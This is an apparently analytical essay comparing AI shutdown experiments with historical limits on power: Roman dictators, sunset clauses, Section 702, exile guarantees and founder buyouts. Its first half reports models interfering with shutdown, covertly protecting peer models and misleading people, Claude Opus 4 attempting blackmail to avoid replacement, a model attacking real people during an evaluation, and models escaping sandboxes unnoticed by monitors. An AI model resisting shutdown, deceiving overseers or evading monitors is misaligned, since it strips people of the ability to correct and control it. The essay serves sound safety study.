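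In *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter reports that many acquaintances prefer OpenAI's approach. They worry that a model with long-term goals could conclude that it must subvert human control for the greater good. They think a model that only follows the day's instructions has no greater good to serve. Short tasks probably reduce the incentive to resist being switched off, since there is less to gain by staying on. They don't remove it entirely, because even a robot told only to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes.

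Thornley doubts that training an agent not to resist shutdown can provide much assurance by itself. A developer might lower an agent's reward whenever it blocks a shutdown button, until it stops blocking it. The agent may have learned to leave all shutdown controls alone, or only to avoid blocking that button. In the second case, it could still build a decoy, make threats or talk people out of pressing the button. Language models may generalise better than this example suggests, because they have learned from text what sabotage and deception are, but a model can recognise sabotage and still commit it.

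The aversion may also be too weak. It could hold throughout training and then give way when the agent finds a chance to achieve far more than it could before. Human promises fail in a similar way when the reward for breaking them grows but the penalty doesn't.

However, even a weak aversion to resisting shutdown would help a POST agent accept it. Such an agent allows shutdown only when resisting has some downside for it, and Thornley notes that even a patchy aversion would add to that downside.

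## Experiments on whether AI models allow shutdown

The theorems about shutdown start from an agent's preferences, which researchers can only infer from behaviour when the agent is a language model. They usually do this by giving the model a job and telling it partway through that its computer is about to shut down.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials testing whether 13 language models would allow shutdown. Each model worked through a few simple maths problems on a simulated computer. Partway through, a notice warned that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The model could ask anyway and let the shutdown leave the set unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

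Several leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with shutdown, at widely varying rates. Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran the trials. The results below come from different stages of its work, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model | Instruction about shutdown | Trials in which the model interfered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | None | 79 of the first 100 |
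| OpenAI's codex-mini | Allow it, even with the task unfinished | 47 percent |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | The same, in the system prompt | 23 percent |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Less strict wording | 93 percent |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Allow it, above every other instruction | 97 percent |
| Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus | With and without a request to allow it | None |

Stricter wording lowered resistance to shutdown in most models, but not in Grok 4. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes the researchers as saying that survival behaviour and unclear instructions "can't be the whole explanation".

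Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. OpenAI trains its models to put such instructions ahead of a user's, and Schlatter and colleagues call the result surprising. It is also a practical problem, because a company that wanted its product to accept shutdown would probably put the rule in the system prompt.

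### What clearer instructions changed

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models had conflicting instructions to solve all the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the test and varied the wording. They applied a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its answers first.

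| What Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions covered | Immediate compliance in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7 percent |
| A request to comply with any shutdown notice | 84 percent |
| Shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100 percent |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100 percent |
| Original wording, but the notice comes after the maths is finished | 100 percent |

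The clearer wording also explained how to comply, because the model had sometimes just stopped responding, apparently interpreting that as what shutdown required. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not try to avoid shutdown in any of 500 trials with the same wording.

A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, repeated part of this on o4-mini. The model interfered in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording. This is somewhat below the original 23 percent, but the difference could be due to chance in a sample this small. The model never interfered when the wording was in DeepMind's style.

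These zeros are encouraging, but they do not show that the true failure rate is zero. Zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and zero in 1,000 trials with up to about 0.3 percent. If people interrupted a widely used model a million times a day, a 0.3 percent rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

The results also depended to a worrying degree on the exact wording. Palisade's clearest instructions would leave a human reader in no doubt, but in Google DeepMind's version of the test they worked less well than DeepMind's own instructions. The DeepMind team takes this as further evidence that the test measures confusion, not a will to survive, and classes the danger as accident rather than misalignment. An operator who writes a seemingly clear instruction still can't tell how well it will work. The team did not test Grok 4, the model whose behavior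 ambiguity explains least well.

### Unfinished work, learned habits or self-preservation

The simplest explanation is that the models were trying to finish their task, like the robot that can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. This fits the DeepMind results well, since resistance vanished when the instructions ranked shutdown above the maths or when there was no maths left to do. When Gemini failed to comply despite being asked to, its written reasoning always mentioned completing the task or not losing its progress.

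Training may have produced a cruder habit. Developers train recent models on huge numbers of maths and programming problems, and reinforce whatever leads to a correct answer. This training often rewards getting round an obstacle and rarely rewards stopping early. A model could learn to treat every set of problems as an exam that someone will mark, whatever the instructions say about shutdown.

In a follow-up test, one reader of Palisade's first results rewrote the instructions as a marking scheme. The model would score points for the maths until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for shutting down. Palisade had found that warning models they would "never run again" substantially raised resistance to shutdown in every model it tried. Under the marking scheme, a very similar warning made no appreciable difference. The reader had tuned the wording on two of the models, so the result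 is only suggestive.

These two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different forecasts. A model that pursues what the user wants should allow shutdown more reliably as it gets better at understanding users, since a user who asks it to allow shutdown plainly wants that. If the model instead pursues high scores, more training of the same kind could make it resist shutdown more often, however well it understands the request.

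Self-preservation for its own sake is the least supported explanation. The best evidence for it comes from the "never run again" warning, but Palisade thought the models had probably recognised that warning as fiction. Gemini also complied every time under clear instructions, even when it faced replacement. Google DeepMind allows that a mild preference for survival might exist but be hidden by the variation that wording causes in the results.

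A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that the clearer instructions had not removed the dangerous reasoning. A model might still work out that staying on helps with its task, but give explicit instructions more weight for now. The commenter expected training on longer projects to strengthen this reasoning, and developers cannot write an instruction against every harmful step that would help with some task. Another commenter replied that there was no need to assume a general tendency to stay on, because reasoning about one particular task could explain all the data.

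The reply is right about the data, but the distinction should matter less as tasks get longer. A model with two sums left to do has very little to protect, but one that manages a company's supply chain never finishes, so a habit of protecting unfinished work would always give it a reason to resist shutdown. B in the earlier inequality would be the value of the remaining work, which would grow as people gave the model more responsibility.

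### Protecting another model

In 2026 a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song tested whether models would also protect each other. The models worked for a fictional AI company, either assessing another model's performance or looking after its files. If they did the job faithfully, the other model, which the researchers call a peer, would be shut down. Nobody asked them to prevent this; they merely had access to documents describing their past dealings with the peer.

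*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes misled people or interfered with a shutdown to protect a peer AI model. The eight were GPT-5.2, two versions of Google's Gemini 3, two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 and three Chinese models. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7 percent of trials, and in another scenario Gemini 3 Pro acted to save its peer in up to 97 percent. The models also protected peers that had been uncooperative, but less often.

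Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. Open refusal is inconvenient for an operator but much safer than covert interference, because the operator knows about the refusal and can give the job to someone else.

Models also treated their own shutdown differently when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its shutdown in 1 percent of trials when alone and 31 percent when it had a peer. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a separate experiment on four models, found even larger increases, from 1 to 43 percent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. It also describes a pattern of full compliance, so the behaviour does not seem to be universal.

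The rates of 1 and 2 percent for models on their own are evidence against a strong drive to survive. The much higher rates suggest that a story about a relationship can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Song's team does not know why. Its possible explanations include role-play, patterns copied from human writing, and safety training against harm being applied too broadly. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers on "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or something like solidarity among AI systems. A test that put a human employee's job at risk instead could help narrow down the explanations. If models protected the human just as often, solidarity among AI systems would be a poor explanation. The team had not yet run that test when Kahn interviewed Song.

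There are good reasons to doubt that such rates would appear in ordinary work. The company was invented, and few real workplaces keep documents about a friendship between two programs, one of which is due for deletion. A model might protect the peer because it is continuing the story it was given, and in such stories the peer is usually protected. Kahn also cites Google DeepMind's March 2026 research on earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid their own shutdown. The scheming depended largely on prompts stressing the goal's importance, which companies hardly ever write, and it almost disappeared without them.

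Song answered that her team's prompts contained no such language. The researchers also ran one scenario through commercial software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently protected its peer. Using this software made the tools in the test realistic, but it didn't make the scenario realistic.

Even a much lower rate would matter for enforcement, because developers commonly use one frontier model to monitor another. A monitor that is lenient toward the other model lowers q, the chance that enforcers succeed. OpenAI's staff similarly weakened the board's power over Sam Altman when they sided with him.

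### Do newer models allow shutdown more readily?

On the maths test, Grok 3 never interfered with shutdown, whereas Grok 4 did so more than nine times in ten. Palisade had made small changes to the set-up between early and later trials that raised the rates, but hardly by enough to explain a jump of that size. Anthropic's newer models, if they changed at all, interfered less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed every shutdown when instructed to, and the two Claude 4 models did so even without the instruction. More capable models therefore don't have to interfere more, and what each developer rewards in training probably matters more than capability.

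No one seems to have published results from the same test on the leading models of late 2026. Developers publish broader tests of behaviour, but the case of Claude Mythos 5 shows the risk of relying on them. Before its release, Anthropic found its behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI afterwards both found it the most aggressive model they tested. They agreed that newer models behaved better but disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

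In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk from the next version was still low, but disputed the company's judgement on automated research.

### When a model suspects a test

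A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people monitor models are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in AISI's test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

Suppose that a model resists one in five real shutdowns but allows every shutdown it believes is a test. If it recognises 96 percent of tests, researchers will see it resist in only 0.8 percent of trials (0.04 × 0.2). They would get the same result from a model that resists 0.8 percent of all shutdowns, real or test, and more trials of the same kind would not distinguish the two models. Observers have the same problem with a president whose term limit is still years away, because the president's behaviour now doesn't show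 whether he or she will step down when the time comes.

Mythos 5.2 only considered that it might be in a test, which is different from being sure of it or acting on it. Anthropic has tried to measure how awareness of a test affects the model's choices, using tools that read its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this awareness was linked to a real choice in 43 percent of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. For earlier models, the figure was 36 percent (Opus 5.5), 35 percent (Mythos 5.1) and 32 percent (Opus 5). cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody knows how far to discount a good score.

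Shutdown tests may be especially easy to recognise, because real operators seldom announce a shutdown while a model is partway through a maths problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, and more often when the scenario involved resisting shutdown.

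A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In DeepMind's trials, Gemini sometimes wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. It did so in 33 percent of the cases where it failed to comply. When the instructions asked it to comply, it failed less often, and 89 percent of those failures included such thoughts. In some of these cases, Gemini may have been trying to win what it took to be a game.

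Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against ignoring bad behaviour whenever a model writes that nothing is real. They recreated the July incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In a separate analysis, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic adds that its models never strayed from trying to solve the exercises they had been set. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is also consistent with a drive to finish the task whatever stands in the way.

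Researchers usually look for signs that a model suspects a test in its written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models AISI tested was about six minutes. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning after learning that they are being monitored.

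Newer models are also better at avoiding monitors when researchers ask them to try. AISI tested Mythos 5.2 with safeguards off and a monitor that saw only its actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a closed-off test environment, the model refused to try in 64 percent of runs. When it did try, it got out without setting off an alarm 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitors caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

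### Low risk, partly for want of ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment in its models is unlikely and that the company would probably limit any harm it caused. The report lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The company first argues that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. To that extent, they are safe for much the same reason that a new president with no allies in the army is safe. That reason disappears as the models become more capable, and safety then depends on whether training has given them a disposition that holds in situations it didn't cover.

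Cullen and colleagues trained models to be neutral about when they shut down, and the effect carried over only partly to an unfamiliar task. Anthropic warns that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts, and may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

Training a model on the test itself could hide such a weakness, as with Thornley's agent that learns to leave only one button alone. A developer could easily train a model on thousands of maths problems with shutdown notices until it complied every time. The model would then score perfectly on Palisade's test, but that would be very weak evidence that it would let people stop it in the middle of a month's work.

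## Powers that lapse by default and safe exits for those who leave

Removing someone from power takes effort, and the people who could do it may be frightened, divided or well paid to do nothing. A law can instead end the power on a set date unless others vote to renew it. It can also make leaving safer and more comfortable, so that fewer leaders want to stay. In the earlier inequality, an expiry date mainly raises q, the chance that enforcers succeed, while a safe exit raises E, the payoff from leaving.

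### Why Roman dictators went home

Two consuls governed the Roman Republic for a year at a time, and in an emergency one of them could name a dictator. The dictator outranked every other magistrate, but he had a single task, such as fighting a war or holding an election, and custom required him to resign when he finished it. Romans used the office at least 85 times in three centuries, according to the University of Michigan Press's description of Mark Wilson's history *Dictator*.

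Ancient writers say a Roman dictator could serve for at most six months. Some recorded terms don't fit that rule, and the historian Livy has one dictator object to the rule as unorthodox. It may therefore have been looser than the tradition suggests. Most dictators seem to have left office as soon as they could. The stories about the earliest ones deserve less trust because they come from much later authors.

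A Roman dictator couldn't appoint himself, and the Senate controlled his access to public money. The consuls stayed in office beside him, so Rome still had a government when he left. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius became dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual against plague. He tried to raise an army for a war instead, but opponents forced him to resign and prosecuted him the next year. Most later dictators were former consuls who could return to a respected place in the Senate, which made leaving fairly attractive.

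The soldiers mattered most. In the early republic they were mainly farmers who served for a campaign and then wanted to go home, and a dictator whose task was over had little to offer them. By the first century BC, armies spent years abroad under one general, and many poor recruits relied on him for plunder and land. Historians disagree about how suddenly this changed. In 88 BC, politicians in Rome tried to transfer command of a lucrative eastern war from Sulla to his rival Marius. Sulla marched on the city in response, and his soldiers followed him even though almost all of his senior officers refused.

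Sulla won a civil war in 82 BC and revived the dictatorship, which nobody had held for 120 years. A law made him dictator with no fixed term so that he could rewrite the constitution, and gave him immunity for everything he had done or might do. He had many of his enemies killed, changed the laws and resigned within about three years of taking office. He had broken the old limit on a dictator's term, but he left when nobody could have forced him to. His immunity and the thousands of veterans he had settled in Italy probably made it easier to leave.

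Julius Caesar held the dictatorship for 11 days in 49 BC and later for about a year. He was then appointed for ten years and, early in 44 BC, for life. A group of senators killed him within two months. An expiry date ends a leader's legal right to give orders, but this helps only if the people with weapons then stop obeying.

### An army that needed Parliament's permission

England made soldiers' obedience depend on Parliament. Since 1628 the law had barred military courts from trying soldiers in England in peacetime, and the ordinary courts had no penalty for mutiny. In March 1689 a regiment loyal to the deposed James II mutinied at Ipswich, refusing to fight abroad for William III, and set off home to Scotland.

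Parliament responded with the first Mutiny Act, which let courts-martial punish mutiny and desertion with death. It took effect on 12 April 1689 and expired on 10 November. Later acts usually lasted a year, and Parliament kept passing them until 1879. A king who wanted a disciplined army therefore had to summon Parliament regularly and stay on reasonable terms with it. If he didn't, his opponents could let the act expire without having to depose him or vote against him.

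Parliament also voted the taxes that paid the troops, and this may have mattered more. After peace with France, Parliament cut the army in England to 7,000 men in 1699, against William's wishes. It also let the Mutiny Act lapse for several years around that time, and the remaining army kept functioning. The two controls worked well together because soldiers' pay and punishment both depended on Parliament, whereas Sulla's men had relied on Sulla for their rewards.

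Even when renewal became routine, the king still had to ask Parliament for it, as the design intended, and expecting to ask again the next year gave him a reason to behave. Parliament still has to renew the law governing the armed forces every five years.

### How often legislatures renew temporary powers

Suppose that two chambers of a legislature each have an independent 60 percent chance of supporting a power. If the power expires unless both renew it, it survives 36 percent of the time. If it continues unless both vote to end it, it survives 84 percent of the time. But if the chambers always agree, it survives 60 percent of the time under either rule. An expiry date therefore matters most when legislators are divided, and less after an attack or at the start of an epidemic, when they often agree.

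| Temporary power | First limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British anti-terrorism act, 1974 | Six months | Parliament renewed or replaced it until a permanent law took over in 2001 |
| 16 surveillance provisions of the US Patriot Act, 2001 | About four years | Congress made 14 permanent in 2006; the other two lapsed in 2020 |
| French state of emergency, 2015 | 12 days | Parliament extended it six times over two years, then wrote similar powers into permanent law |
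| British Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Two years | Most of the temporary powers ended on time or early |
| US surveillance under Section 702, 2008 | Over four years | Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024; it lapsed in June 2026 |

These are prominent cases, and a full count would probably include many routine powers that lapsed unnoticed. Still, the United States provisions that lapsed did so only after about 18 years. The coronavirus powers may have been easier to give up because most people could tell the emergency was ending and ministers gained little by keeping them.

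It also matters who can renew a power, because an annual expiry date does very little if the promiser can renew it alone. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept one concerning Iran in force since 1979. Congress could originally end an emergency by its own vote, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling undermined that arrangement. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. When it voted in 2019 to end an emergency at the Mexican border, President Trump vetoed the resolution.

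### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that Section 702 had an automatic repeal date from the start. An estimated 349,823 people or groups were targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also pick up messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant.

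Section 702, a US spying power, was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and the Brennan Center described opposition in both parties to renewing it without reforms. Congress postponed the date to 12 June. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence agencies. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reports that Democrats opposed an extension after this, and the power lapsed. The case illustrates the purpose of expiry dates well, because legislators could reconsider a power when the person in charge of it changed.

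The surveillance itself continued because orders already in force remain valid until they expire, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). A special court reportedly approved a year's collection in March 2026, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

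The government has strong reasons to want the power back. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes senior Democrats on the intelligence committees pressing for renewal before the newly elected Congress takes over. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform.

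According to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026), supporters hoped to put the renewal of Section 702 into the annual defence bill. By 18 November negotiators had not settled whether to include it. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Demand Progress announced that it and 26 other groups had signed a letter against the plan. Members who dislike Section 702 would have to vote against the whole defence bill to stop the renewal, so the sunset clause would no longer give them a separate vote. The Mutiny Acts had used the same kind of link against the king, by making the army he needed depend on Parliament's consent.

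Regular renewals can still improve how a power is used, even if it never lapses. The 2024 extension wrote into law the FBI's internal procedures for approving searches of Americans' data. The number of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Some of the procedures existed before the law, so it doesn't explain the whole drop. But agencies that must soon ask for renewal have a reason to fix their practices beforehand.

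### Leaders who are afraid to leave

Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled Gambia for 22 years, lost an election in December 2016 and conceded. A leading member of the winning coalition then said publicly that Jammeh would be prosecuted, and within days Jammeh rejected the result. He left in January 2017, with West African troops already in the country. Regional and international bodies had promised to protect him and his lawful property, and Equatorial Guinea took him in. The troops raised q and the guarantees raised E, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

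The political scientist Alexander Baturo found a similar pattern in a broader study of presidents and term limits. Presidents were less likely to leave on time where office was more profitable and where they had more to fear after losing it. This supports the idea that E matters, but the effects are difficult to separate because corrupt presidents tend to have more to fear, more to gain by staying and more control over the courts.

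Daniel Krcmaric, another political scientist, found that until 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities fled into exile about as often as other leaders did. That October, British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London on a Spanish warrant, which showed that a leader might not be safe abroad. Since then, leaders responsible for atrocities have been about one-sixth as likely as others to go into exile. Krcmaric argues that they now have more reason to fight on, so wars may last longer.

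One objection to offering leaders immunity is that it rewards wrongdoing. Victims lose their chance of justice, and a president who expects a pardon can steal or kill at less risk. Krcmaric calls this a dilemma because he also finds that the threat of prosecution deters some leaders from committing atrocities. Immunity helps remove a guilty leader but makes later leaders more likely to commit crimes.

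A narrower guarantee would reduce the problem. It could provide a pension, bodyguards and protection from politically motivated charges, but no immunity for mass killing. It could also lapse if the president stayed past the end of the term, which would give the president a reason to leave on time. Such a guarantee would do little for someone like Jammeh, whose main fear was a trial for serious crimes, but most presidents at a term limit aren't in that position.

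### Guarantees that later governments can break

Pinochet lost a vote on extending his rule in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990. He was protected by an amnesty, eight more years as head of the army and then a seat in the Senate for life. These protections held while he commanded the army. Chile's Supreme Court removed his immunity in 2000, but he died before any court could convict him.

Charles Taylor of Liberia left power under a foreign guarantee. He resigned in August 2003, with rebels close to his capital, and went to Nigeria, which had offered him asylum even though an international court had already charged him. Less than three years later, Liberia's new president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, asked for his return, and Nigeria handed him over. He received a 50-year prison sentence in 2012. The outcome was just, but it gave the next leader offered asylum good reason to doubt the offer.

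A promiser who doubts that a guarantee will be honoured needs a much larger one. In the earlier worked example, he would have left if E had been 20.5 points higher. If he thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that his successors will honour a guarantee, it has to be worth 41 points to him. This assumes that a broken guarantee leaves him no worse off than having none, which Taylor would probably have disputed. If it leaves him worse off, the guarantee has to be worth even more.

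A guarantee is more believable if those who might break it would also lose by doing so. Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that former dictators were less likely to face severe punishment when the new democracy kept a constitution that the old regime had written. Such a constitution protects many other members of the old elite, who will defend it for their own sake. But the public then has to live with rules that favour the old elite, sometimes for decades.

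### Naming a successor

Leaving power to an ally may not protect a leader, because a successor can gain popularity by attacking corruption under the previous president. José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola, who had postponed elections for years, stepped down in 2017 in favour of João Lourenço, his party's candidate. Within months Lourenço dismissed dos Santos's daughter as head of the state oil company, and prosecutors later put dos Santos's son on trial.

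Constitutional rules of succession seem more reliable than personal choice. Anne Meng studied succession rules in African countries and found that peaceful handovers were more likely where the constitution set out the procedure and specified which office-holder came next. Rivals then have less to fight over, because everyone knows whom the others will accept.

Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found that dictatorships with succession rules had fewer coup attempts. They argue that people who expect a turn at power have less need to seize it, and that the rules make it harder for plotters to recruit others. This helps stability more than it helps promises to step aside, because a coup is one of the few things a dictator may fear, and a leader whose allies are waiting patiently can stay longer. Many handovers under these rules also happen because the leader has died. Succession rules help most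 when combined with a fixed date for leaving, as in Mexico, where the ruling party replaced its president every six years for most of the 20th century.

### The Ibrahim Prize

Mo Ibrahim, a British-Sudanese telecoms billionaire, set up a prize in 2006 for African leaders who govern well and leave office on time. Winners get $5 million over ten years, then $200,000 a year for life, and can apply for another $200,000 a year for charity, according to Campbell's *Yet Again, No Mo Ibrahim Prize Awarded*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Niger's Mahamadou Issoufou Awarded Mo Ibrahim Prize for Excellence in African Leadership* says the prize frees winners from money worries that might otherwise keep them in office.

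Few leaders have met the standard for the Ibrahim Prize. Winners must have gained power democratically, kept to their constitutional term, left office within the previous three years and shown exceptional leadership, according to The EastAfrican's *No winner of 2019 Ibrahim Prize for Achievement in African Leadership*.

| Prize years | Winner |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Joaquim Chissano, Mozambique |
| 2008 | Festus Mogae, Botswana |
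| 2011 | Pedro Pires, Cape Verde |
| 2014 | Hifikepunye Pohamba, Namibia |
| 2017 | Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, Liberia |
| 2020 | Mahamadou Issoufou, Niger |
| 2009, 2010, 2012, 2013, 2015, 2016, 2018, 2019, 2021, 2022, 2023 | None |

That makes six winners in 17 years. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2024) counts seven because it includes an honorary award to Nelson Mandela, who had retired before the prize existed. When nobody won for 2015, the foundation's chairman said it had "deliberately set a very high bar" (Africanews, 2016).

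A high bar makes the prize more of an honour but a weaker incentive. If a president thinks he has a one in five chance of winning by leaving on time, the prize is worth an average of $100,000 a year to him over the first decade. A president who controls an oil company can make far more by staying. An honest president might care about the money, but was probably going to leave anyway. The leaders whose departure is most in doubt are also unlikely to qualify, because the committee would have to overlook how they had governed.

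Nobody seems to have shown that the prize changed a president's decision. It may still help by giving retired leaders a public role and making a timely exit more admired. That would raise R, the value of reputation, and could affect presidents who never win. For the problem of money, a modest pension guaranteed to every departing president would probably do more than a large prize that most never receive.

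### Buying out a founder

A company can offer a founder a court-enforceable deal that pays her to give up control, which a country can't easily offer a president. In the earlier example, a founder kept control worth $150 million to her because her 10 percent share of the $1 billion gain from ending it was only $100 million. If the company pays her $60 million, she ends up with $154 million (the payment plus 10 percent of the remaining $940 million), and the other shareholders gain $846 million. Both sides do better, and the votes and the money can change hands on the same day.

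Share unification means replacing two classes of shares with one. The most famous payment for it went to Frank Stronach, founder of the Canadian car-parts company Magna. He owned less than 1 percent of the equity but controlled about two-thirds of the votes. In 2010 Magna gave him cash and ordinary shares worth around $860 million for his high-vote shares, roughly 19 times the market price of the same number of ordinary ones. Many investors thought this outrageous, but most of the outside shareholders who voted approved the deal.

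Shmuel Hauser and Beni Lauterbach studied 84 share unifications in Israel, some of which compensated holders of high-vote shares with extra stock. Controlling shareholders got more when they gave up more voting power, and less when institutional investors owned more of the company. That fits an ordinary bargain, in which the price depends on what the seller loses and how hard the buyers bargain.

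The evidence on whether companies gain is mixed. Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that 121 European companies that voluntarily unified their shares rose in value afterwards relative to similar firms. Kim and colleagues' American results, described earlier, were less favourable. Companies choose when to unify, often just before they need new investors, so neither result shows what would happen if every founder sold.

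The prospect of a large payment for giving up control also gives founders a reason to demand more votes before listing and to refuse a sunset clause. Studies of single deals can't detect this effect. A founder who has already accepted a clause shouldn't be paid for obeying it. A buyout makes most sense where the company has no sunset clause, and the outside shareholders should vote on the price.

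### What Anthropic promises retired models

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every AI model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

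The company's reasons are partly practical. When a model is retired, users who like it lose access and researchers can no longer study it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also mentions risks to safety and to the models' welfare, if they have any. The safety concern came from tests in fictional scenarios, where Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried blackmail to avoid being replaced. If a model's behaviour depends on whether retirement means deletion, keeping its weights might make it less likely to resist.

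Storing old models' weights is cheap. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Ordinary cloud storage for that costs a few hundred dollars a year, though protecting the files from thieves costs more. Running old models for the public is expensive. Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called Anthropic's commitments better than anything he had seen from other labs, but also wanted some continued access to old models.

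Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. Kellogg's (2025) *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* records that the model's answers about its retirement were generally neutral. Its answers included requests to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to a particular model. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. As an exception, the company kept it available to paying users, with a weekly newsletter of its essays (The Decoder, *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*).

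Like a model's other statements about shutdown, these interviews are weak evidence of what it would do. Most of the argument for a safe exit also depends on an analogy with people. Jammeh wanted to stay out of prison, but a model may have no preference about its weights, in which case storing them does not change the inequality.

No one appears to have published a test of whether commitments to preserve model weights affect behaviour. The closest evidence is the effect of Palisade's "never run again" warning. A promise of preservation might have the opposite effect, though the models may have treated the warning as fiction. A stored copy of the weights also won't help if a model interferes with shutdown mainly to finish its work.

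Researchers could test this fairly easily by running the same shutdown scenario many times and varying only whether the notice states that the operators will keep the weights, states that they will delete them, or doesn't mention them. They would need to repeat the test with a model trained on documents describing the commitments, because a model in ordinary use would learn of them that way, if at all. They should also include a version in which resisting shutdown would let the model finish its task. If a promise to keep the weights reduced resistance only when the model had no task left to finish, developers would still need to train models to stop halfway through a job.
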